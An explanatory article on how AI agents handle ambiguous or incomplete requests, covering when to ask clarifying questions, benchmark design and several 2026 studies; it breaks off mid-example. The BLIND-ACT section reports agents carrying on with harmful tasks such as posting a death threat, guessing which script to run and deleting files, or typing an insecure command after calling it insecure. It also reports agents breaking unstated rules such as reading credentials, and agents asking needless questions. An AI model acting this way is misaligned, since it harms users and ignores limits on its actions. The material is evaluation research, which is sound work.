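Some requests have several possible readings. *AM-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change. Someone who writes "sort out the wrong total in the sales report" could want any of the three. A sensible default is to explain the error and offer to correct it, because that does no harm if the user wanted more. If a request mentions Portland without saying whether it means Oregon or Maine, neither city is a safe default in the same way, so the agent may have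 to ask.

Sometimes the request leaves out information that the agent can find on the computer. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to add slides to a presentation without a written style guide, so it must work out the font, layout and colours from the existing slides. An agent should search before it asks, because asking about something in the user's own files wastes the user's time.

A request can also contain contradictory demands. Suppose a user wants a two-page letter to fit on one page, in 12-point type, with nothing cut. If no layout achieves this, the agent should stop, explain the conflict and let the user decide which demand to give up. Some contradictions are only apparent. If an old email and a newer one give different deadlines, the agent can usually resolve the contradiction by checking which deadline is current.

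In the fifth case, the user hasn't formed a preference yet. *AcCoRD* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who realises they need checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it. If the agent had asked beforehand about other requirements, the traveller would probably have said, honestly, that they had none. The agent does better to show a few real options and let the traveller react.

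The same request can fall into different cases for different people. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price or neckline, participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature, and no feature except gender was equally easy or hard for everyone. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study had no comparison group, so some participants may have formed a view simply because the researchers asked twice. The results still suggest that a clarifying question often fails because the user doesn't know the answer.

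An agent that decides not to ask can still tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to unclear queries into three groups: asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Stating the assumption gives the user a chance to correct it if it is wrong, even if the report is otherwise identical to one from an agent that noticed nothing.

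### When a question is worth asking

The basic reasoning about when to ask is much older than today's agents. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft calendar assistant that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. The two thresholds came from comparing the expected value of each choice, and they could change with the situation. For example, an unwanted pop-up is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should then be surer before it acts.

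Modern agents usually start from an explicit request, so they need a simpler rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the likeliest reading is right, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong one, and $c$ the cost to the user of answering a question. An agent that goes ahead with the likeliest reading is wrong with probability $1-p$ and expects to lose $(1-p)L$. An agent that asks pays $c$ and then gets it right. It should therefore ask when

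$$(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose that an agent is 80% sure the user means Portland, Oregon, that a ticket to the wrong Portland wastes \$200, and that asking takes \$5 worth of the user's time. Guessing has an expected loss of $0.2 \times 200 = \$40$, so the agent should ask.

Suppose the user wants a copy of "the report" in a backup folder and two files fit that description. The agent is again 80% sure which one the user means. Copying the wrong file leaves the original untouched and takes about \$2 worth of time to fix, so the expected loss is only \$0.40 and the agent should proceed. Because asking would cost more than fixing the mistake, the agent should proceed even if it is much less sure.

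This rule is a special case of a more general one, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to agents based on language models. The agent holds a belief $b$, which gives a probability for each thing $\theta$ the user might want. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available action $a$:

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

The agent then imagines each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$, works out the updated belief $b_y$, and averages:

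$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

It asks the question with the largest value after subtracting $c$, and stops when no question is worth its cost. In the Portland example, acting now is worth −\$40 and acting after the answer is worth \$0, so the question is worth \$40 before subtracting $c$. Unlike the simple rule, the general rule doesn't assume that one answer resolves the ambiguity or that every wrong reading costs the same.

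The general rule also identifies useless questions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, what it may do, or the value of its options. Asking a traveller to choose between window and aisle is pointless when only middle seats remain. "Shall I pay now?" can be worth asking even if the agent is certain of the answer, because the reply gives it permission.

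### Where the rule breaks down

An agent has to estimate $p$. In the Portland example a rough estimate is often enough, because the agent should ask at any $p$ below 97.5%. But an agent that is right 80% of the time and believes it is right 98% of the time will calculate an expected loss of \$4 and book the ticket without asking. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that agents tend to be systematically overconfident. An agent that never thinks of speaker notes will also assign no probability to them, so it won't ask about them.

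A single confidence score can also mix two kinds of doubt. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts look alike or because the user didn't mention a size, and only the second doubt calls for a question. Matsnev has the agent rate its confidence in its next action separately from how complete the request is, and the agent asks when the request seems too incomplete. This is a better signal, but the threshold for asking is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on $L$, so the agent would treat the flight and the file copy alike.

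The results from Dong, Hu and colleagues show how bad estimates can undermine a sound rule for when to ask questions. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But at the highest penalty per question in a guessing game, it averaged −0.96 points, when asking nothing would have scored zero. A policy that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so unless the model was unlucky, it must have overestimated the value of its questions.

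Irreversible losses are harder to handle because they may be impossible to quantify sensibly, as when an agent deletes the only copy of someone's photographs or sends a salary list to the whole company. For actions like these, an agent can often do better by reducing $L$ than by refining its estimate of $p$. It can move the photographs to the bin, leave the email as a draft or choose a refundable fare. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't identify a meeting time, it displayed the relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing an appointment.

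Interruptions also add up. Dong, Hu and colleagues penalize every question equally, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A tenth question is probably more annoying than the first, and a question that arrives after the user has gone to lunch can delay the work for an hour. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software engineering tasks, warns that excess questions waste effort without improving the result, partly because they fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

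Judging each question separately can also make an agent ask too little. For example, a long task might raise ten small doubts, each with an expected loss of \$4. At \$5 per question, the agent never asks and expects to lose \$40. One message covering all ten points might take \$15 worth of the user's time.

### How checkable tests filter out ambiguity

Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about whether agents make these choices well. The argument for this has four steps:

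1. A benchmark that checks work automatically needs an agreed set of correct results.
2. An ambiguous task has no such set, because the correct result depends on what the user meant.
3. Benchmark builders therefore rewrite ambiguous tasks or remove them.
4. Scores on the remaining tasks therefore say little about how an agent handles ambiguity.

A task can have more than one right answer, as long as the set of accepted results is agreed. A checker can accept many layouts for a slide or many routes to the same booking. It could also accept a ticket to either Portland, but it would then pass an agent that sent the user to the wrong one. Human judges could decide each case individually, but two judges who read the request differently would give different verdicts on the same work.

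If "ambiguous" covers all five cases, some ambiguous tasks do have a correct result. When the missing information is in the user's files, or when two records conflict and one is clearly out of date, the task has a definite answer that a checker can test for. The challenge labels in *OSWorld 2.0* fit this pattern. Of its 108 tasks, 43 involve unstated information and 39 involve conflicting sources, but only six are tagged for proactive interaction, meaning the agent has to ask the user.

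Benchmark builders report rewriting or removing unclear tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* removed any task that stayed ambiguous after revision. *WebChoreArena* told its annotators to eliminate ambiguity from both the tasks and the scoring. It acknowledges that agents need to handle vague instructions in real life, but explains that "we prioritize clear evaluability". Three people checked the tasks for each website, but many ambiguities were found only when agents attempted the tasks, which led to several more rounds of revision. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, lists corrections to 71 tasks in WebArena, an older benchmark. Many fix plain errors, such as an order count of 24 that should have been 21, but one changes "around" to "near" in an instruction.

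Clarifying the tasks prevents false failures, which matter more as agents improve. But a score of 90% then describes performance on requests that several people have already clarified. Ordinary users send their requests without having three annotators check them first.

Some ambiguous tasks still get through the filter. Epoch AI found many moderately ambiguous instructions in OSWorld, and *WebChoreArena* reports that roughly 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. Scores on these tasks don't measure how well an agent handles ambiguity, because the ambiguity is accidental and the checkers accept only the reading that the task's author had in mind.

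### Tests that reward lucky guesses

One WebArena task asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under \$20. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was marked as failing, because the reference answer was that the site can't sort by rating and the category has too many products to check. Both responses are defensible, and the instruction doesn't indicate that the author wanted the second.

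The result is worse for an agent that asks. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 Portland bookings, 80 for users who mean Oregon and 20 for users who mean Maine, and the harness has no way to contact the user. An agent that always books Oregon scores 80%, while one that stops to ask gets no reply, books nothing and scores zero. With real users and the costs above, the guessing agent wastes an average of \$40 per booking and the asking agent costs \$5, so the benchmark ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

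With only one such booking in the benchmark, the guessing agent scores either 100% or zero on it, depending on which city the author had in mind. Choosing OSWorld's FAIL action wouldn't help, because it earns credit only on impossible tasks. Training an agent to do well on tests like these would teach it to guess.

### Hidden intentions and simulated users

Ambiguous tasks can still be checked automatically. The builder can write down exactly what the user wants, leave part of it out of the instruction, and give the missing part to a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. The checker then compares the result with everything the user wanted. For example, Dong, Hu and colleagues shortened shopping requests like "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "buy a t-shirt". The original product remained the correct answer, and an agent could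 discover it by asking.

OSWorld 2.0 does this in a longer task, in which the agent applies for a DS-2019, a document that some visitors need for a US visa. After filling in nine questionnaires, the agent should notice that the financial certificate on file shows \$12,000, but the programme costs \$18,000. In the run that *OSWorld 2.0* describes, the agent stopped and asked for an updated certificate, then flagged details in the new file that looked suspicious. In weaker runs, the agent submitted the incomplete application.

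The simulated user can be quite dependable in such a narrow role. OSWorld 2.0 reports that human reviewers checked replies from its simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 20 situations from each of 20 tasks involving interaction, and judged them all reasonable. It isn't clear how those 20 tasks relate to the six with the proactive tag. The six make up only 5.6% of the benchmark, so an agent could fail all of them and still complete more than 94% of the tasks.

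A benchmark that tests whether agents ask questions also has to discourage needless ones, or an agent could do well by asking about everything. Matsnev leaves half the tasks fully specified, so an agent that always asks is wrong half the time. HiL-Bench, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalises both asking too much and failing to ask when necessary. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each task into an optimisation problem. A program calculates how much worse the agent's plan would be without each hidden fact, so the benchmark can determine whether a question was worth asking without relying on anyone's opinion.

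The second step of the argument is therefore wrong about tasks with missing facts, because the hidden intention supplies an agreed correct result. A hidden intention can also handle some contradictory demands. In *AcCoRD*, a simulated traveller may want an upgrade to business class for under \$150 when none exists, but will accept one for \$200 once the agent explains the problem. Such tasks can be scored, and benchmarks have few of them because builders chose to leave them out or found them expensive to build.

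The reply is less convincing for preferences that the user hasn't formed. *AcCoRD* includes "triggered preferences", which the simulated user reveals only when the agent mentions a specific feature. In one example, a shopper buying protein powder wants a tub of exactly 19 servings but doesn't say so until the agent mentions that size. The preference was in the simulated user's instructions from the start, so the test measures whether the agent happens to mention the right detail. A real shopper who saw the same tub might not care. Unsurprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied far fewer of these preferences than of the ones it could ask about.

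Saracay and colleagues model the process more carefully in the CoShop benchmark, which covers clothes, films and books. Their simulated user starts out aware of only a few preferences. The agent can bring out easy ones, such as price, by asking, but others appear only after it shows an example or explains a technical term. At the end, the user picks one of five recommended items using only the preferences formed so far. An agent that finds the right sweater can therefore still fail if it hasn't helped the user recognise it.

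Even so, the correct sweater is chosen before the conversation starts. A real customer bought it, and the simulated user's preferences all come from its features. Saracay and colleagues also assume that a preference never changes once formed, though they acknowledge that real preferences may. If people build their preferences as they go, different examples could have led the same customer to another sweater and left them just as happy, but CoShop would record that as a failure. CoShop also can't measure whether an agent that shows only expensive sweaters is helping the customer discover a taste or steering them towards one.

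A test could instead measure things that don't depend on one correct result. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without waiting for a request, suggests measuring how often and when an assistant interrupts, how serious its mistakes are, how easily users can correct its assumptions, and how it responds when their preferences change. For most of these measurements, researchers would need real people to use an assistant for weeks, so the results would be slower to collect and harder to reproduce than those from a program that checks which product is in the basket.

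## Experiments that test whether agents ask

Researchers can test whether agents ask by hiding a fact from the agent and giving it to a simulated user. Most of these experiments start from tasks that other benchmarks have already made clear. With the request "Move Thursday's budget review to Friday at 3 p.m.", an experiment would go like this:

1. Confirm that agents can do the task when they have the full request.
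2. Remove a fact, such as the time, so that the agent reads only "Move Thursday's budget review to Friday."
3. Run agents on the shortened request to see whether the missing fact matters. If they all find the time in an email, it doesn't.
4. Give the missing fact to a simulated user and let the agent send it questions.
5. Compare the success rates and count the questions.

Three success rates show how much of the loss the answers made good:

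$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{with user} - \text{without user}}{\text{full request} - \text{without user}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the full request, 40% with a shortened one, and 70% with the shortened one when it can ask questions. The answers restore 30 of the 50 percentage points lost, or 60%.

### How LHAW removes information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to tasks from three benchmarks: 13 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, 75 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which agents do through external tools. The office tasks come closest to desktop work.

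A language model first splits each request into separate facts and sorts them into four types:

- the goal, such as which report to produce;
- constraints, such as "under $500" or "only active customers";
- inputs, such as the file that holds the data;
- context, such as the meaning of a company's jargon.

It scores each fact 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (how much damage a wrong value would do) and on guessability (how easily an agent could work the value out). The best facts to remove are those with a high criticality × (1 − guessability). This product is 1 for the required name of an output file, because a wrong name makes the task fail and the agent can't find the right one on the computer. It is 0.5 for an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder.

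A fact can be removed from a task by deletion, vague wording or generic wording. For example, one spreadsheet task specifies sky-blue header cells (#87CEEB) and horizontally centred values. Deleting the centring requirement leaves "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is not a realistic instruction from a manager. The colour becomes "a specific shade of blue" in the vague version and "an appropriate color" in the generic one.

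Requests with vague wording are the hardest. On 233 shortened office requests, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 29.6% when details were deleted but 19.2% when they were replaced with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may make a confident but wrong assumption about a phrase like "the file", while an obvious gap may prompt it to ask. The released benchmark deletes details, so its gaps are probably easier to notice than those in real requests.

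Agents then attempt each shortened task several times. If every attempt fails, the task is "outcome-critical". If some succeed and the attempts end differently, it is "divergent", and if all succeed, it is "benign". The team discarded cases where the deletion created a different but clear task, such as when "all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "all users". The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants.

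These labels depend on which agent makes the attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the outcome-critical software repairs without asking any questions, while GPT-5.2 passed none.

### What the answers restored

The simulated user, GPT-4.1 by default, received both versions of the request and a list of the removed facts. The agents' instructions said that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The results therefore show how agents behave after being warned about gaps, a warning ordinary users rarely give.

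The table gives pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a question | Full request | Fact missing | Fact missing, user available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% |
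| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 53.8% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 86.7% | 73% | 72% |

Averaged over the models tested, the answers restored 56% of the loss on MCP-Atlas, 33% on SWE-Bench Pro and 19% on TheAgentCompany. TheAgentCompany's office tasks were hard to begin with. Agents had fully completed only seven of the 33 that the team considered, so the team chose tasks on which agents had got at least halfway.

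Small gains in the table are weak evidence that asking helps. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on the software repairs, yet its average partial score there was seven points higher when questions were allowed. That difference must come from chance or from the changed instructions. The 32-point gains on MCP-Atlas are much too large to explain that way, and they came mostly from the outcome-critical variants, as expected. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% on those variants and from 90% to 100% on benign ones.

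Without a user to ask, Opus passed between 37% and 42% of the MCP-Atlas variants that lacked a goal, a constraint or an input, so it made little difference which of these three was missing. It passed 92% of the variants that lacked context, so it could usually work out the background for itself, but that figure probably represents 11 out of only 12 variants.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. A language model that reviewed the conversations found excessive questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any. The most common fault it recorded, for all the models, was putting several questions into one message. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since users may prefer one interruption to several.

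The agents also often detected that information was missing but failed to identify what it was. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs but still scored 26 points lower than it did on the full requests. The reviewing model judged that the agent had asked too little in 48% of the failed runs with questions, compared with 26% of all runs with questions. It judged that the agent had asked about the wrong thing in 58% of those failed runs, compared with 41% of all runs with questions.

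### The same gap in different harnesses

LHAW varies the model but keeps the harness fixed within each benchmark. *AM-Bench*, released in October 2026, varies both. It runs five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tool-use tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has a full version and six others, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary, or names the file without saying what to do with it. AM-Bench runs each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, each limited to five minutes.

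The benchmark checks separately whether the agent completed the work and whether it obeyed the constraints, and success requires both. Nobody answers the agents' questions, so the last column of the table estimates the effect answers would have had.

| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Succeeded, if questions had answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
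| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

To get the estimate, the researchers take every run that contained a question and replace its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version. If $q$ is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, $s$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, and $F$ is that average, the run counts as

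$$\hat{s} = (1-q)\,s + q\,F$$

This also shows roughly how often agents asked. No run succeeded when a constraint was missing, so the estimated 3.2% comes entirely from runs in which the agent asked a question. If those runs would have succeeded at the usual 76.5% rate for full requests, agents asked in about $3.2/76.5 \approx 4\%$ of cases. When the goal was missing, the 24-point gain means they asked in at least 24% of cases, and closer to a third under the same assumption.

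The difference makes sense because an agent with no goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while an agent that is missing a rule can keep working. It can open a file it should have left alone and finish the job without any sign that it did something wrong. The zero in the bottom row is harsh, since nobody had told the agents about the rules they broke. Still, the rules cover things like reading credentials, where a careful assistant might have checked first.

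How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for agents in the other three harnesses. OpenAI's Codex harness had a success rate 2.3 points higher than NullClaw's when questions got no reply, but NullClaw's estimated success rate is 6.4 points higher than Codex's when questions are answered. A benchmark with no user to answer questions would therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

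Results on complete requests didn't predict results on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete requests, but came fourth and last of the five models on incomplete ones. Waiting for answers doesn't fully explain their low ranks, because the order of the models was the same in the estimates with answers. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw also affected models differently, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

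Guesses also changed from run to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model with the highest average on incomplete requests, succeeded in at least one of three runs in 39.9% of cases and in all three in 11.0%.

The estimates with answers are probably too high because they assume that any question recovers all the missing information and that the agent then performs as if it had read the full request. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.2 should have scored close to 100% on MCP-Atlas, but it scored 74%.

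### Burger orders and visa forms

*AM-Bench* and LHAW treat a request as either complete or incomplete. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of clarity for 240 tasks on 25 phone apps. If a user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, a "detailed" instruction lists every menu to open, and a "standard" one gives the whole order without the steps. An "incomplete" instruction asks only for a Filet-O-Fish meal, and an "ambiguous" one asks only for a hamburger meal.

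The ice option is in a collapsed menu and has a default setting, so an agent can complete the purchase without noticing the choice. Sun and colleagues score each requirement separately, so the agent gets credit for the right burger even if the drink is wrong. They also grade the agent's questions, to distinguish an agent that found out what the user wanted from one that guessed correctly.

According to *AM-Bench*, AppWorld-UL (2026) checks whether agents ask for missing facts, tell the user when a task is impossible, and seek approval before acting.

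The main evidence for desktop agents comes from the six OSWorld 2.0 tasks that require the agent to contact the user. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% on these tasks and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, although the two models scored almost the same on the whole benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* interprets this as a sign that Opus is better at knowing when to pause and ask. But with only six tasks, the 8.9-point gap equals about half the credit for one task. Partial scores also include credit for work unrelated to asking, so neither figure measures how often the model asked.

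The visa task among them, Task 024, gives the agent plenty of help. The user wants a DS-2019 application filled in, says it is their first, and asks the agent to review everything carefully before submitting. The website warns that it will reject applications without sufficient funds. In the successful run, the agent reported the \$6,000 shortfall at step 283. It then questioned the replacement certificate, which was in a hidden folder under a random name and had the same account number, period and deposit date as the old one.

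Even an agent that can notice a suspicious certificate after nearly 300 steps, with warnings from both the user and the website to be careful, may miss a problem that nobody has hinted at.

### Agents that carry on regardless

Some requests should make an agent stop even if it could finish. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) built BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 such tasks, on OSWorld. They call the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of its feasibility, safety or context "blind goal-directedness". A language model judged whether the agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had succeeded. The judge agreed with human labels 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

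| What should make the agent stop | Example | Agent set out to do it | Agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text that the user wants posted online is a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguity | The user wants "the script" run, but there are two, and a wrong guess deletes all the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradiction | The user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

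Across the nine models, agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 95.5%. The last column is lowest for contradictions partly because nearly half of those tasks are impossible. One is to create a 20,000 GB swap partition on a 54 GB disk. Some agents failed to do this through the settings window, then tried the command line and left the virtual machine unable to start.

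The team refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the 80.8% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use. The models are also old, from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI has since published results for a different set of computer tasks that it selected to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of them, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. These are OpenAI's own tests and can't be compared directly with BLIND-ACT, but they suggest that newer models are considerably more careful.

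Llama 3.2 11B, an older model, set out to take the undesirable action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%, because it was bad at using a computer. The leading agents are now skilled enough that this limitation no longer protects users.

### Remedies and their cost in needless questions

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the agent's instructions. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to consider safety, feasibility and context, blind goal-directedness fell from 80.8% to 65.2%. It fell to 61.4% when they also told agents to pause and reflect before each step. Claude Opus 4 improved far more than most, from 63.3% to 21.1%. In one run with the first prompt, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone full access was insecure and recommended a safer setting, but then typed the insecure command.

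BLIND-ACT can't measure the downsides of the extra caution. All its tasks are designed to catch agents that go ahead when they shouldn't, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. LHAW gives a better idea of the downsides, because Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was and counted its questions across 300 runs on MCP-Atlas.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions | Gain in partial score |
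|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing extra | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with you and waiting for questions; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, but another 80 questions added only 2.3. The agent therefore seems to have asked its most useful questions first, and a user who dislikes interruptions can avoid a third of them and keep most of the benefit. The agent was also somewhat selective about where it asked, averaging 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy one.

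Making an agent plan more carefully can lead it to ask more questions without raising its success rate. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 73% of runs with its ordinary harness and in 80% when it had to write an explicit plan first. In the runs where it asked, it averaged 1.8 questions with the ordinary harness and 2.5 with the plan. Access to the user raised its success rate by 6.5 points with the ordinary harness and by 6.0 with the plan.

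A second remedy, from Matsnev, is to estimate separately how incomplete the request is. It was tested with five models on shopping tasks and on household chores in a text simulation. On the chores, it raised F1 by 73% compared with a single confidence score. F1 combines the share of gaps the agent catches with the share of its questions that are justified.

The results for individual models are much less consistent. On the chores, DeepSeek V3.2 asked questions in response to 93% of the incomplete requests, but only 59% of its questions were justified. Since about half the requests were complete, it must have questioned roughly two-thirds of those too. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's questions about chores were justified, but it missed half the gaps in the requests. In the shopping tasks, it missed about 90% of the gaps, and almost three-quarters of its questions were unnecessary.

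Average task success across five benchmarks was also lower with the separate estimate of incompleteness (27.0%) than with a simple confidence score (28.6%). In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to its next action. The 1.6-point drop is small and could be partly chance, but it affects every task, including those with clear requests.

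Training, the third option, has less evidence behind it and needs more resources. Matsnev mentions SAGE-Agent, which is trained to ask clarifying questions, and notes that such methods require labelled data and access to the model. Microsoft's training on hotel bookings stopped a small model from changing a reservation without approval. This suggests that rewarding correct final records can teach an agent not to act without approval, but it doesn't show how many needless questions such training would cause.

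OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fills in routine gaps from context and "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". When the model runs in Codex, it can send a question and continue with work that doesn't need the answer. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. This is close to the rule of asking only when a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. Continuing to work also reduces the delay each question causes, because a slow reply no longer stops the whole job.

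The announcement illustrates this behaviour with examples but gives no score, so the evidence is only the developer's own account. LHAW tested GPT-5.2 and *AM-Bench* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and little can be inferred from either result about a model that OpenAI describes as an improvement on this point. A fair outside test would include many complete requests, so that it could count needless questions as well as useful ones.

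### Whether simulated users behave like people

Most of these results depend on a language model playing the user, which must answer only from the information it is given. *DETOUR* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model did this, using questions from people who half-remember something, such as a film whose title they have forgotten. The agent can search the web and question a simulated user, who answers from a file that usually contains an image. At first, only 83.1% of the replies followed from the file. In the rest, the simulated user may have been doing some of the agent's reasoning for it. The team tried 20 alternative prompts and raised the figure to 97.5%, but the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both wrote and judged the replies.

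A simulated user can follow its script perfectly and still be unlike a person. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked "What movie did I watch?", which was what the user was trying to remember. It kept rephrasing the question and eventually gave the wrong film. A real person would probably have lost patience, but the simulated user described the image again. Claude averaged 8.86 questions per task, compared with 4.64 in solutions written by people. Its accuracy was lower on tasks where it asked more, perhaps partly because hard tasks prompt more questions.

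Simulated users also have exact preferences. In LHAW, the standard prompt tells the simulated user to compare the two versions of the request and supply the exact missing values. If the agent asks which colour the header cells should be, the simulated user can reply "#87CEEB", where an actual manager would say "blue" or "whatever we used last time". Saracay and colleagues studied 25 shoppers, and each needed help before they could state a preference about at least one feature of a sweater. The simulated users' exact answers probably make asking look more effective than it would be in an office.

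Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. LHAW's simulated user for MCP-Atlas must not guess or use common sense, and has to say that it can't remember anything outside the original request. A colleague who had forgotten a file name might suggest looking in last month's folder. So on a particular task, an agent could score higher or lower with a simulated user than it would with a person.

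These experiments understate the burden of answering questions. A simulated user replies at once, never changes its mind and doesn't get annoyed by repeated questions. Telling an agent that the user is a busy executive changes the agent's behaviour, but its questions still take up nobody's time. The number of questions is therefore only a rough measure of the time and goodwill they would use up with a real person.

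These tests also simulate only one user, whose answer is treated as final. If the organiser of the budget review confirms that it should move to Friday at 3 p.m., these tests would count the request as resolved, even though another attendee leaves at three.

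## Conflicting preferences and the choice of a fair outcome

Suppose the attendee who leaves at three o'clock objects to the organiser's new time for the budget review. The agent now knows what both of them want, so asking the organiser to clarify the request won't help. One of them has to give something up, and the agent needs a way to decide who.

### Four kinds of conflict

Records can conflict, as when two emails give different dates for the review and the agent has to work out which is current.

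One person's aims can conflict too. A traveller may want both the cheapest flight and the fastest, which may be different flights. The choice can't be looked up in any record, but the traveller can make it, though perhaps only after seeing some options.

When people's interests conflict, no one person can settle the matter by stating a preference. The organiser can say that three o'clock suits them, but it may not suit everyone else.

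People can also disagree about who may decide. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give the example of a CEO who tells a shared assistant to halt developing new models and an engineer who tells it to continue. The assistant has to determine whether the engineer has any say in the decision before it weighs the two requests.

The "conflict disambiguation" challenge in *OSWorld 2.0* covers only the first kind of conflict, between records. In the purchase-order task, for instance, the manager's latest correction overrides the earlier rules, and the agent doesn't have to weigh one team's needs against another's. An agent could therefore do very well on this challenge and still be bad at weighing people's interests. The models that XLANG Lab tested did poorly at resolving conflicting records, which was among their lowest-scoring challenges.

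### Three people and three meeting times

Ana, Ben and Chi need to meet, and each of them gives points to three possible times.

| | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 4 | 11 | 18 | 3 | 132 |

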